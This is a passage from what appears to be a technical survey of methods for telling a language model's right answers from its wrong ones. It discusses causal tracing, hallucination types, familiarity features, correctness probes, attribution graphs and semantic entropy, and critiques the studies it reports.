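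An answer recurs if it is among the model's top three predictions for at least five wordings of the prompt, such as "X was born in" and "X is originally from". PrISM checks for three biases: the subject and the answer may share a word, the subject's name may be typical of a country, or the prompt may favor one answer whatever the subject, as when "Adam Doe was born in" leads to "London". Saynova and colleagues use Wikipedia page views for a fact's subject to estimate whether a model has memorized the fact.

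Saynova and colleagues built these sets for GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, and two Llama 2 models from 2023. One reason was that earlier studies of factual recall had used 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, and had assumed that it recalls the fact each time. Saynova's team judged that 510 of these answers probably relied on a rule of thumb, and that 365 were about subjects too obscure for the model to have memorized.

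PrISM produces clean examples of each type but doesn't sort every prediction. For instance, if its name filter flagged "Astrid Lindgren", the prediction "Sweden" would not count as exact recall. Nor would it count as a rule of thumb, because those examples use only invented people. PrISM therefore leaves out the ambiguous cases, in which a stored fact and a rule of thumb give the same answer.

### What causal tracing found

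Saynova and colleagues then looked for differences inside the models with causal tracing, a method from earlier research:

1. Run the model on the prompt, and record its internal states and the probability of the predicted word.
2. Run it again, but corrupt the representation of the subject, which usually lowers that probability.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but restore one recorded state, at one word and one layer. Measure how much of the lost probability returns.

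If corruption lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.10 and restoring one state raises it to 0.35, that state recovers half of the loss.

In GPT-2 XL, the most important states for exact recall were in the middle layers at the last word of the subject. They came from the feed-forward blocks, which process each word separately and which earlier researchers had identified as the likely store of facts. The late layers at the end of the prompt mattered most for guesses and generic text, and no single position was decisive for rules of thumb.

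Saynova and colleagues mixed examples of recall, rules of thumb and guesses in roughly equal parts, and the average looked like the pattern for recall. A researcher who saw only the average would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other two-thirds of the examples.

A second intervention blocked the final position from reading the subject. This lowered the predicted word's probability by about 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesses and 7% for generic text. The average effect on rules of thumb was small, which is odd for answers that depend on the subject's name, but that group also includes answers that the prompt favors regardless of the name.

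A small neural network also sorted predictions into the four types, using the causal tracing results for three positions in the prompt. It was right 72% of the time for GPT-2 XL and 78% and 74% for the two Llama models, compared with 25% by chance. However, the examples of each type came from different sources, so the network may partly have learned to tell invented names from famous ones, or Wikipedia sentences from short templates. The method also takes a lot of computation, because tracing three positions across GPT-2 XL's 48 layers requires at least 144 restorations per prompt.

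The study doesn't compare precision between types, so it gives users no reliability estimate. The recall examples were all chosen because they were correct, and the rule-of-thumb examples use invented people, who have no true birthplace. The guesses concern real subjects, so researchers could measure their precision, but the main text gives no figure. A useful next step would be to apply the classifier to answers not selected for correctness and count how many are right in each group.

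### Errors from ignorance and errors despite knowledge

Other researchers sort only the wrong answers, which they call hallucinations. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, separate errors that occur because the model lacks the fact from errors that occur although it can supply the fact under another prompt. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on two collections of general-knowledge questions:

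1. Ask each question six times, once with the model's most likely answer and five times with some randomness.
2. If the model never gives the right answer, count the question as one on which it lacks knowledge. If it is right all six times, count the fact as known. Leave out everything in between.
3. Ask the known questions again under a different prompt. Any wrong answer is now an error despite knowledge.

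They used four kinds of prompt for the last step. One simply told the model to be factual and precise, and another phrased the request in the voice of an invented persona. A third described two students, Alice and Bob, taking a hard test that they need only to pass. The fourth put three wrong answers to other questions before the real question. Simhi and colleagues then tried to repair the errors by adding an instruction to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text". The ranges cover all three models and both collections:

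| Prompt | Known questions answered wrongly | Errors despite knowledge that the instruction fixed | Errors from ignorance that it fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be factual | 4–12% | 17–34% | 2% |
| Persona | 4–13% | 21–35% | 2–3% |
| Alice and Bob | 4–14% | 17–28% | 1–2% |
| Wrong answers first | 11–24% | 9–51% | 1–3% |

In the mildest setting, Llama-3.1-8B named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal when given an ordinary prompt, but named the Arctic fox when told to be factual.

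The difference between the last two columns is large, but part of it comes from how the errors were selected. For the first group, Simhi and colleagues chose errors on questions that the model had answered correctly six times under another prompt, so almost any further change of wording could bring back some of the right answers. The first row suggests that this happened, since the repair was close to a rewording of the instruction under which the model had failed. The distinction still helps users choose a remedy, because they can try another prompt for the first kind of error but need an outside source for the second.

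A linear classifier could partly distinguish correct answers, errors from ignorance and errors despite knowledge using the models' internal states. It was right about half the time in the three milder settings and 60% to 70% of the time when wrong answers came first, compared with a third for guessing. Among questions that two models both knew, their sets of errors overlapped by only 10% to 36%, so a list of one model's errors would be a poor guide to another's.

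### Confident errors

Measures of a model's certainty miss some of its errors despite knowledge. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) tested three such measures: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, and how much repeated answers differed in meaning. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated correct answers from errors. Between 10% and 40% of the errors despite knowledge still counted as confident.

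Models fine-tuned to follow instructions did worse. In one test, the original Mistral model assigned a probability of 0.5 or more to about 20% of its wrong answers, while the instruction-tuned version assigned 0.9 or more to about 20% of its own.

To rule out chance, the researchers compared the confident errors under the Alice and Bob prompt with those under a prompt written in the voice of a child. For Llama on trivia questions, the two sets overlapped by 27%, compared with 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. Chance alone therefore doesn't explain the confident errors, but they may not have a mechanism of their own, because a question with only a few plausible answers could produce high probabilities under both prompts.

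The follow-up *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) combines the two distinctions, dividing errors by whether the model has the fact and whether it is certain. To check the first division, the researchers used steering, which changes the model's activations while it runs. They reasoned that steering can bring out a fact only if the model has stored it. Steering reduced errors by up to 22% when the model had the fact and by less than 8% when it didn't. Both figures are upper limits, so they give little information about the typical difference. But steering acts on the model's internal state, so it is a more independent check than another change of prompt.

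The follow-up reports that models made confident errors despite knowing the answer at rates of 9% to 43%. Some general methods for reducing errors did disproportionately badly on these cases, and a method that used probes designed for them did 1% to 5% better. The gain is modest, but it suggests that at least some confident errors leave a trace inside the model that doesn't show in its output probabilities.

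### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

A model may answer wrongly because it fails to detect that the subject is unfamiliar. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for an internal signal of familiarity in Gemma 2, a family of small models from Google. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got everything wrong.

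Ferrando and colleagues then searched the models' sparse features for those active on known subjects but not unknown ones, or the reverse. An "unknown" feature's score is the share of unknown subjects on which it is active minus the share of known ones. A feature active on 90% of unknown subjects and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. To find general features, they ranked each by its lowest score across the four kinds of subject. The best "unknown" feature responded to "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine".

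Next, they changed these features in a version of the model that can decline to answer, using 100 questions about unknown subjects:

- Strengthening the "unknown" feature raised refusals to almost 100% for every kind of subject in the smaller Gemma model.
- Removing the model's ability to write to that feature greatly reduced refusals.
- Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly. In one case, the model then invented details about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss.

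The researchers made strong changes, about twice the size of normal activations at that point. They tried random features at the same strength for comparison, which makes it less likely that disruption alone caused the refusals. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The features also affected how the model retrieves facts. Some attention heads normally move the subject's attributes from its name to the end of the prompt. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made these heads pay less attention to the name, even for known subjects.

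*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. On this account, the model declines to answer by default, but a familiar name activates "known entity" features, which suppress the refusal. This can go wrong when the name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact. A review of the paper gives the example of Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher whose name may be familiar enough to suppress the refusal even if the model can't answer the question. The model may then produce a plausible guess.

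If this account is right, the model should invent some answers about moderately famous people, whose names are familiar but whose details it never learned. Familiarity would also be the same for every question about a person, so it couldn't separate a right answer about Karpathy's employer from a wrong one about his publications.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predict whether a single answer is right. They examined the state of an instruction-tuned Gemma model just before it answered each question, excluding questions it declined to answer. One feature separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUC-ROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, this feature is active on phrases about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a fire whose cause "remains under investigation", so it is plausibly a sign of uncertainty. But many of the wrong answers may concern unfamiliar subjects,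 and if so, the feature would partly repeat the earlier distinction between familiar and unfamiliar subjects.

Familiarity can also accompany a wrongly learned fact. The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* reports that Gemma 2 2B confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic. Steering the familiarity features worked on this wrong fact too.

### Wrong answers by way of recall

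Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, turn this problem into a general objection. They argue that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something about the subject, and not whether the result is true. For example, a model may have a strong association between Barack Obama and Chicago. If it uses that association to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of", the answer is wrong, but the association is real. (The paper's example of a correct use is that Obama studied in Chicago. In fact he taught there, and studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.)

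The researchers asked Llama-3-8B and a Mistral model for the father, mother, spouse or birth date of people listed in Wikidata, a public database. To sort the wrong answers, they blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. They called an error associated if it depended on the name more than the average correct answer did, and unassociated otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

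Inside Llama, the associated errors looked much like correct answers. Disrupting the name's representation or the state at the end of the prompt affected both similarly. So did blocking attention to the name, but Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that this similarity follows from how they sorted the errors. In a late layer, the end-of-prompt states for unassociated errors formed a separate cluster, while those for associated errors overlapped with those for correct answers. When little information about the person reaches the end of the prompt, the state there depends mostly on the wording, which is the same for all prompts of one kind. Unassociated errors may therefore be harder to recognize in ordinary use, where wording varies more.

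Cheang and colleagues then tested how well different signals separated each kind of error from correct answers, using equal numbers of both:

| Signal, Llama | AUC-ROC, unassociated errors | AUC-ROC, associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |
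| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

All six signals worked well on unassociated errors, but probability and popularity were no better than chance on associated ones. Probes trained on both kinds of error were also worse at finding unassociated errors, with an AUC-ROC of about 0.8 instead of 0.9.

In a further experiment, they trained Llama to decline questions on which it had made unassociated errors and to keep its correct answers. It then declined on 82% of new unassociated errors, 28% of associated errors and 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. The last two rates are nearly the same, so this training did not separate associated errors from correct answers. When Llama was trained on associated errors instead, it declined on only 33% of new errors of that kind.

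The evidence for a real overlap is fairly good, but the way the errors were selected probably exaggerates it. Cheang and colleagues defined associated errors as those that depend on the name more than the average correct answer does, so any signal that treats dependence on the name as a good sign will tend to rate these errors as safe. A fairer test would compare them only with correct answers above the same cut-off. The experiments also tested only two small models on four kinds of fact about people, and the models produced short completions without reasoning first.

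### How each study defined its types

Whether these groupings support the case for looking inside a model depends on what the researchers used to define them:

| Study | Basis for the types | Role of the internal state |
|---|---|---|
| Saynova and colleagues | Outputs, plus page views and invented names | Compared between types afterwards |
| Simhi and colleagues, ignorance or error | Outputs | Used to predict the type |
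| Simhi and colleagues, confident errors | Outputs and their probabilities | None in defining the types |
| Simhi and colleagues, both distinctions | Outputs and their certainty | Steering checks the division by knowledge |
| Ferrando and colleagues | Outputs, which label each subject as known or unknown | Searched for features that match the labels |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Internal features | Defines the mechanism |
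| Cheang and colleagues | Both: correctness, then an intervention on attention | Sorts the wrong answers |

Grouping answers by the model's outputs can't by itself show that internal states improve a reliability estimate. Suppose a user asks a question six times and trusts the answer only if it is always the same. That may work well, but it requires no access to the network's internal states. To improve on this method, internal states would have to predict the group with less computation than repeated questioning takes, or separate right answers from wrong ones within a group.

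Assigning most of these types also requires knowing the correct answer. For example, a response can be labeled an error despite knowledge only once someone knows it is an error. Cheang and colleagues' intervention does not require this, because a user could block attention to the name for any answer and place the answer in a group before checking it. However, they applied the cut-off only to errors, so the precision of the resulting groups is unknown.

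A rough calculation shows why the grouping's precision would be worth measuring. If half of Llama's correct answers were above the cut-off, the group that depends strongly on the name would contain 1,753 correct answers and 1,406 errors, a precision of 55%. The other group would contain 1,753 correct answers and 7,381 errors, a precision of 19%. Overall precision was 29%, so the grouping would be informative even though the first group mixes correct recall with associated errors. It might still add little information beyond the answer's probability, which also separates unassociated errors well.

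### If right and wrong answers share a mechanism

If the objection is correct, grouping by recall can raise Llama's precision from 29% to at most 71%, because a perfect filter for unassociated errors would leave 3,506 correct answers and 1,406 associated errors. A user could give each remaining answer a 71% chance of being correct but couldn't tell which ones were wrong. If the refusal rates of the model that learned to decline held for the whole dataset, it would answer 39% of the questions with a precision of only about 51%.

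Associated errors are also more common on subjects users are likely to ask about. Cheang and colleagues divided people into three levels of popularity. Associated errors made up 14% of Llama's answers about the most popular people, compared with 1% for the least popular.

Other results suggest that the overlap is only partial. Given an associated error and a correct answer, the best probe still ranked them in the right order 69% of the time, and the targeted probes in *HACK* helped with confident errors. Some associated errors may also be errors despite knowledge. A model that says Obama was born in Chicago might answer "Honolulu" under another prompt, in which case steering or rewording could help. Cheang and colleagues did not sort their errors this way, so it is unclear how many were errors despite knowledge.

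"Recall" may also describe the mechanism too broadly. In the Obama example, the wrong answer seems to depend only on the name, while a correct one should also depend on the words "was born in". A researcher could replace those words with "works in" or "studied in" and see whether the model still answers "Chicago". This test doesn't require knowing the right answer, but an unchanged answer would be only a warning, because many people work in the city where they were born.

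Dividing the answers more finely would not help if the model has stored a wrong fact and retrieves it the same way it retrieves correct ones. The claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Dubai may be an example. For errors that internal states don't reveal, Cheang and colleagues recommend an external check, such as a fact-checking tool or a search for a document that states the fact.

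## How mechanism-based methods compare with confidence scores and trained detectors

A researcher who sorts answers into recall, rules of thumb and guesses has to choose those types in advance. A correctness probe doesn't need predefined types, because it learns from examples which internal states accompany right answers. Probes and confidence scores both take little compute, so a mechanism-based method has to improve on them to be worth the extra work.

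### How a probe learns to detect errors

Researchers usually build a correctness probe for a language model as follows:

1. Ask the model questions with known answers, and mark each of its answers as right or wrong.
2. Choose a layer and a token, and record the activations there as a vector **h**.
3. Find weights **w** and a constant *b* so that *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^−(**w**·**h** + *b*)) is close to 1 for right answers and close to 0 for wrong ones.
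4. Repeat this for other layers, and keep the one that works best on answers held back from step 3.

The product **w**·**h** multiplies each activation by its weight and sums the results. Suppose there are only two activations, with weights 2 and −1, and *b* is −0.5. An answer with activations 1.2 and 0.4 then has a total of 1.5, including *b*, so *p* is 0.82. An answer with activations 0.3 and 0.9 has a total of −0.8, so *p* is 0.31. During fitting, a right answer adds −log *p* to the loss and a wrong one adds −log(1 − *p*), so the probe's confident mistakes add the most. Researchers often add a penalty for large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights can fit a small sample by chance.

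Probes may not need many labels. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests a simpler rule that averages the vectors for right answers and for wrong answers, then checks which average a new answer is closer to. On GPT-2, this rule had an AUC-ROC of 0.69 with 25 labeled examples and 0.76 with 100. But AUC-ROC only measures how well the rule ranks right answers above wrong ones, and estimating reliability would take more labels.

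A high score also doesn't show what the probe has detected. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes a probe that predicted, before the model had written any code, whether the program would pass its tests. The probe had an AUC-ROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone scored 0.657, perhaps because longer tasks tend to be harder.

### Where in an answer the signal is strongest

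Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that how well a probe works depends heavily on which token it reads. Earlier probes usually read the last token of the answer or of the question. Orgad's team read the tokens that contain the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". The signal was strong right after the question, weakened as the model wrote, and peaked at the answer tokens, most often in the middle and later layers.

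The table gives the AUC-ROC for two small models on trivia questions, on sentences in which the model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and on mathematics problems:

| Signal | Mistral, trivia | Mistral, pronouns | Mistral, math | Llama 3, trivia | Llama 3, pronouns | Llama 3, math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest raw score among the answer's tokens | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
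| Asking the model whether its answer is right | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe on the answer's last token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The probe on the answer did best in every comparison, but its lead over the raw output score ranged from 0.04 on Llama's trivia answers to 0.39 on Mistral's pronoun answers. The probe on the last token did worse than the output score in two comparisons, so a weak probe result may only mean that the researcher probed the wrong token. Probing the answer also requires an extra step to find it in the text, for which Orgad and colleagues used a language model.

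### Using a probe on another task

Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the other nine. Most had an AUC-ROC above 0.5, but they rarely did better than the model's raw outputs on the same data, which weakens the evidence for a general internal signal of truth.

The test also favored the probes by counting an AUC-ROC of 0.3 as 0.7, on the grounds that a reversed signal is still informative. A user would need labeled answers from the new task to know whether to reverse the scores.

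Probes transferred better between tasks that require similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that a model has several "skill-specific" signals and no universal one. If so, a probe is tied to a mechanism, even though researchers can train it without identifying that mechanism.

Cho and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer models. They trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and tested them on science questions, common-sense questions and factual claims. They also trained probes on several datasets at once and tested them on a dataset left out of training.

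| Model | Trained and tested on TruthfulQA | Trained on TruthfulQA, tested elsewhere | Trained on several datasets, tested elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.751 | 0.509 | 0.561 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.970 | 0.648 | 0.799 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.930 | 0.394 | 0.806 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.905 |

Training on several datasets helped all five of the instruction-tuned models that Cho and colleagues tested but barely helped the GPT-2 models. They say probes fail on new datasets because each dataset's signal points in a different direction in the space of activations. On another dataset, HaluEval, probes trained on TruthfulQA scored 0.18 to 0.47, while probes trained on HaluEval itself scored 0.99, and the two directions were almost at right angles. The 0.99 score could also mean that HaluEval's right and wrong answers differ in some superficial way.

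In these experiments, the researchers gave the models prewritten right and wrong answers, so the probes learned to recognize false statements rather than the models' own mistakes. The two tasks are related, but a model's own errors may be harder to detect because the model has just produced them as its most likely answer.

Other recent tests had mixed results:

- *No Answer Needed* (2025) trained a probe on trivia questions, reading the model's state before it answered. The probe transferred to the other datasets better than classifiers that used only the text of the question, except on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.
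- *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) reports good transfer in both directions between GSM8K and olympiad problems. In each case, the transferred probe beat every baseline.
- *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) measured how far a probe's accuracy exceeded that of always guessing the more common label. A Llama model's probes kept 81% of this margin on new datasets. Probes for a Gemma and a Qwen model did worse than the constant guess on average.

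The first two results fit the idea that transfer depends on shared skills, since both sets in the second test are mathematics. The third shows that transfer also depends on the model.

Campos and colleagues also tested how well probes that predict whether a program works transfer between puzzles and practical tasks, using two models and both directions. The plain confidence score beat the probe in three of the four transfers, by 0.03 to 0.12. In the fourth, the probe led by only 0.006.

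### Classifying the graph of a computation

A probe reads the activations at one point, whereas an attribution graph shows how they led to the output. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active internal features, and the candidate output tokens. Each connection is weighted by how much one node contributed to another. To make the contributions to a node add up to its total input, researchers hold parts of the network, such as the attention weights between tokens, fixed at their values from that run. If three features then contribute 3, 1 and −1 to a fourth, its total input is 3.

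Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, used such graphs to find wrong steps in written-out solutions by Llama 3.1 8B. Their method, circuit-based reasoning verification, works as follows:

1. Train a transcoder for each feed-forward block. This is a substitute that produces nearly the same output but uses at most 128 active features at a time, from a list of 131,072. Put the transcoders in place of the blocks.
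2. Run the modified model to the end of a solution step, and trace the contributions backward from its output to build the graph.
3. Keep the nodes and connections that account for most of the influence on the output, for example 80%.
4. Summarize the graph with a fixed list of statistics.
5. Train a classifier on the statistics of right and wrong steps. Zhao and colleagues used gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the previous ones.

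The statistics fall into three families. Removing one family at a time from the arithmetic test showed how much each contributed:

| Family | Examples | AUC-ROC without it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole graph | Number of active features; probability of the most likely next token | 0.896 |
| Nodes | Average and highest activation; influence on the output; active features at each layer | 0.883 |
| Connections | Density; hubs; shortest path from input to output | 0.909 |
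| None removed | | 0.925 |

The connections distinguish a graph from a list of activations, but they mattered least. Much of the signal may therefore come from how active the features are, which a researcher could measure without tracing most of the graph.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on true-or-false expressions, arithmetic, and the word problems of GSM8K. They compared it with ten simpler methods, of which five used only the model's outputs and five used its internal states. In the table, "best simpler method" is the highest AUC-ROC among those ten:

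| Method | True-or-false expressions | Arithmetic | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.529 | 0.542 | 0.559 |
| Best simpler method | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |
| Graph classifier, trained on the same task | 0.759 | 0.925 | 0.702 |
| Trained on true-or-false expressions | – | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| Trained on arithmetic | 0.616 | – | 0.570 |
| Trained on word problems | 0.458 | 0.551 | – |
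| Trained on all three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |

The graph classifier had a clear lead on a familiar task, but did worse than the best simpler method in five of six cases on an unfamiliar one. Training it on all three tasks restored most of the performance, as training on several datasets had for Cho's probes. But its training data then included examples of every task in the test, so the result doesn't show how it would do on a new one.

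### How strong the evidence for graphs is

The probe is the weak point of the comparison. On two of the three tasks, the best linear probe used layer 0, which represents the words before the model processes them. Probes did much better on Orgad's mathematics problems, though those tests used whole answers and different data. Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations over the whole step, which may have diluted the signal. They also tried the last token, with slightly worse results, but did not try the token containing the result of the calculation, which Orgad's findings suggest probing.

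Wrong steps were also rare, making up only 0.2% of the true-or-false steps. That left about 250 examples, which is very few to fit a linear probe with 4,096 weights. The graph classifier used a much shorter list of statistics, so a fairer test would give the probe a similarly short summary of the activations.

A logistic regression on the same graph statistics scored 0.764, 0.895 and 0.738 on the three tasks, beating gradient boosting on two of them, so the advantage did not come from the choice of classifier.

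On the arithmetic task, a threshold that flagged 95% of the wrong steps also flagged 37% of the right ones. Since 1.2% of steps were wrong, it would flag about 11 wrong steps and 366 right ones in every 1,000.

Zhao and colleagues also used the graphs to find ways to repair errors. In one example, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 7 by 14 too early. The graph contained a highly active feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero, the model added 7 first and reached the right answer, 147. In a second example, they strengthened a multiplication feature, and the model handled a minus sign correctly.

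This shows that the features affected the answer, which a probe's score alone can't show. But two chosen examples don't show how often the repair works or how often it would break a correct step. Suppressing multiplication when the model should add might help regardless of what caused the mistake. The examples also don't test the summary statistics that the classifier used.

Zhao and colleagues present their method as a scientific tool rather than a practical monitor. It takes far more computation than a probe because it needs a graph for every step. Training the transcoders took 32 high-end processors, and a developer would have to train new transcoders for another model.

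### Graphs of answers based on retrieved documents

Retrieval-augmented generation searches for relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt. The model may answer wrongly even when the documents contain the answer. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) built attribution graphs for Llama 3 8B on three sets of questions that require facts from several passages. They merged all the features at each word, so their graphs show how words influence one another at each layer.

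The graphs of right answers had longer paths and more connections, with influence less concentrated in a single hub. In wrong answers, more influence went directly from the question to answer words that matched the documents, and less went between the words of the question. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model had matched surface wording without working out the question's meaning. This is plausible, but harder questions could also produce both different graphs and more errors.

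The detector is a neural network trained on the graphs to identify wrong answers. Its inputs are each word's role (such as question or answer), how connected each word is, the strength of each connection, and statistics for the whole graph. Each set of questions provided 500 graphs for training and validation and 500 for testing, half of them from wrong answers.

An answer is usually called faithful if the documents support it. The study calls its two classes faithful and unfaithful, but the labels came from another language model that judged whether each answer was correct, so the detector estimates correctness. A correct answer that the model remembered from training would count as faithful even if the documents didn't support it, and a wrong answer copied accurately from a misleading passage would count as unfaithful.

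The method's average accuracy was 11.53% higher than the only baseline's, which prompted the model to judge whether its answer was right and took the more likely of "yes" and "no". It is unclear whether the 11.53% is relative or in percentage points, though elsewhere the study uses a relative figure, describing a rise from 56.5% to 61.6% as a 9% improvement.

The comparison also favored the graph detector, which learned from labeled answers while the baseline had no training. A model that says "yes" too readily can still rank its answers well, and a threshold fitted to the same labels would correct for its bias toward "yes". Guo and colleagues didn't compare the detector with a probe or test it on a question set other than the one it was trained on. The result shows that the graphs contain information about correctness, but it doesn't show that a user needs graphs to get that information.

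They also tried to prevent errors by changing the model's attention. In early layers, they strengthened attention within the question and weakened attention to the documents. In later layers, they strengthened the question's influence on the answer. These changes raised accuracy from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more right answers out of 667. They had used the same 667 questions to find the pattern the changes were meant to correct, so the gain could be smaller on new questions.

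### Large comparisons in image classification

Simple and elaborate methods have been compared for longer on image classifiers. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* (Jaeger et al., 2023) compared methods from separate fields that measure a network's uncertainty, learn to predict its errors, or check whether an input resembles the training data. Across six datasets and several kinds of distribution shift, using the largest softmax probability as the confidence score worked best overall.

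*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt et al., 2022) compared nine confidence scores on six medical imaging datasets. None of the more advanced scores consistently beat the softmax probability. The study covered only images from the same source as the training data, so it gives no evidence about how the scores perform on images from a new hospital.

Later work has not produced a clear replacement. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* compared 18 methods on 44 datasets of images and tables and found no single best method. Chapagai and colleagues' heatmap measure also added almost nothing to the margin.

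None of these comparisons included groups based on causal tests, so they don't rule out an advantage for grouping by mechanism. But they show that a new method can beat a few chosen baselines and still do worse than the softmax probability in a broader test.

The softmax probability is less suitable for language models than for image classifiers. An image classifier gives each possible answer one probability, but a language model can divide its probability among "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra". Each wording may then look unlikely even if the model always gives the same answer.

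### Comparing several answers to the same question

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this problem by comparing meanings. The user samples several answers to a question, and a second model groups those that mean the same thing. If a share *p*(*c*) of the answers falls into group *c*, the estimated semantic entropy is −Σ *p*(*c*) log₂ *p*(*c*).

Suppose six of ten answers name Canberra as the capital of Australia, three name Sydney and one names Melbourne. The entropy is about 1.3 bits, which indicates that the model is uncertain. If all ten name Sydney, the entropy is zero, and the method does not detect the error.

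Cho and colleagues tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, where such consistent errors are likely. On four models, it scored 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 for probes. Its scores probably understate its value, because the task was to tell right from wrong prewritten answers, while semantic entropy describes the model's own answers to a question. Computed in the usual way, it would be the same for a right and a wrong prewritten answer to the same question.

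Probes also lost their advantage on more ordinary questions. For Qwen2 7B, asking the model whether an answer was true scored 0.93 to 0.95 on three datasets, while the rule based on average vectors scored 0.91 to 0.97. In Cheang and colleagues' experiments, the best probe and agreement between repeated answers both had trouble detecting errors that depended strongly on the person's name.

Orgad and colleagues also found that a model's consistent errors are hard to detect from its internal state. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, then trained probes to predict the pattern of those answers from the model's internal state as it produced its single most likely answer. The probes identified questions that drew many different answers with an AUC-ROC of 0.84 to 0.90, but scored only 0.59 to 0.67 at identifying questions on which the model usually repeated the same wrong answer.

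Sampling and probing can work together. When Orgad and colleagues used a probe to choose among the 30 answers, accuracy rose on all three tasks, by as much as 30 to 40 points for some groups of questions that the model rarely or only sometimes answered correctly. Semantic entropy can't provide this improvement because it scores the question without showing which answer is right.

The same limit applies to EigenScore, which measures how much a model's internal states vary across several sampled answers. Campos and colleagues compared it with methods that read a single pass and found that it had no consistent advantage in predicting which problems a model would solve.

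Sampling also takes a lot of compute. For an answer of 98 tokens, ten samples take about 980 forward passes, which is fewer than counterfactual simulation needs with 16 verified examples. Semantic entropy then needs a second model to compare the meanings of the samples. If a user generates several answers anyway, as programmers often do with code, the samples take no extra compute. Han and colleagues trained probes in 2024 to predict semantic entropy from the model's internal state without sampling. The probes take much less compute, but they still measure uncertainty, so they can miss confident errors.

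### The methods side by side

The entries in this table come from different models and datasets, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The labels listed are those needed to compute a score or form a group. Every method needs additional labeled cases to turn its output into a reliability estimate. "No result" means none of the studies discussed so far reports one.

| Method | Labels needed | Access to the model | Extra cost per prediction | Error detection under distribution shift |
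|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | None | Output probabilities | None, or one pass if the model judges its own answer | Nearly unchanged in new programming languages; often worse on altered prompts |
| Semantic entropy | None | Sampled text | Several full answers, plus comparisons of meaning | No result |
| Correctness probe | Right and wrong answers | Activations | Very little | Often poor on tasks that need other skills; better after training on several datasets |
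| Attribution-graph classifier, solution steps | Right and wrong steps | Weights and activations | One graph per step | Below the best simpler method in five of six transfers |
| Attribution-graph classifier, retrieved documents | Right and wrong answers | Weights and activations | One graph per answer | No result |
| Value probing | Right answers | Activations, with a located variable | Very little | Ahead of simpler methods in new programming languages for one of two models |
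| Counterfactual simulation | Right answers | Ability to change activations, with a located variable | One run per verified example | Best on eight of ten altered prompts; mixed results on code |
| Anomaly detection on activations | Trusted answers | Activations | Little | No result |
| Clusters of selected neurons (NeuCEPT) | None | Activations | Little | No result |

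## What to do when no method separates good predictions from bad

A user may have no score or grouping that separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones on the task at hand. This can happen in four situations, and each calls for a different first step:

| Situation | Example | First step |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has tested a method on this task | Groups based on selected neurons, for X-rays from a new hospital | Label a sample of answers and test the confidence score |
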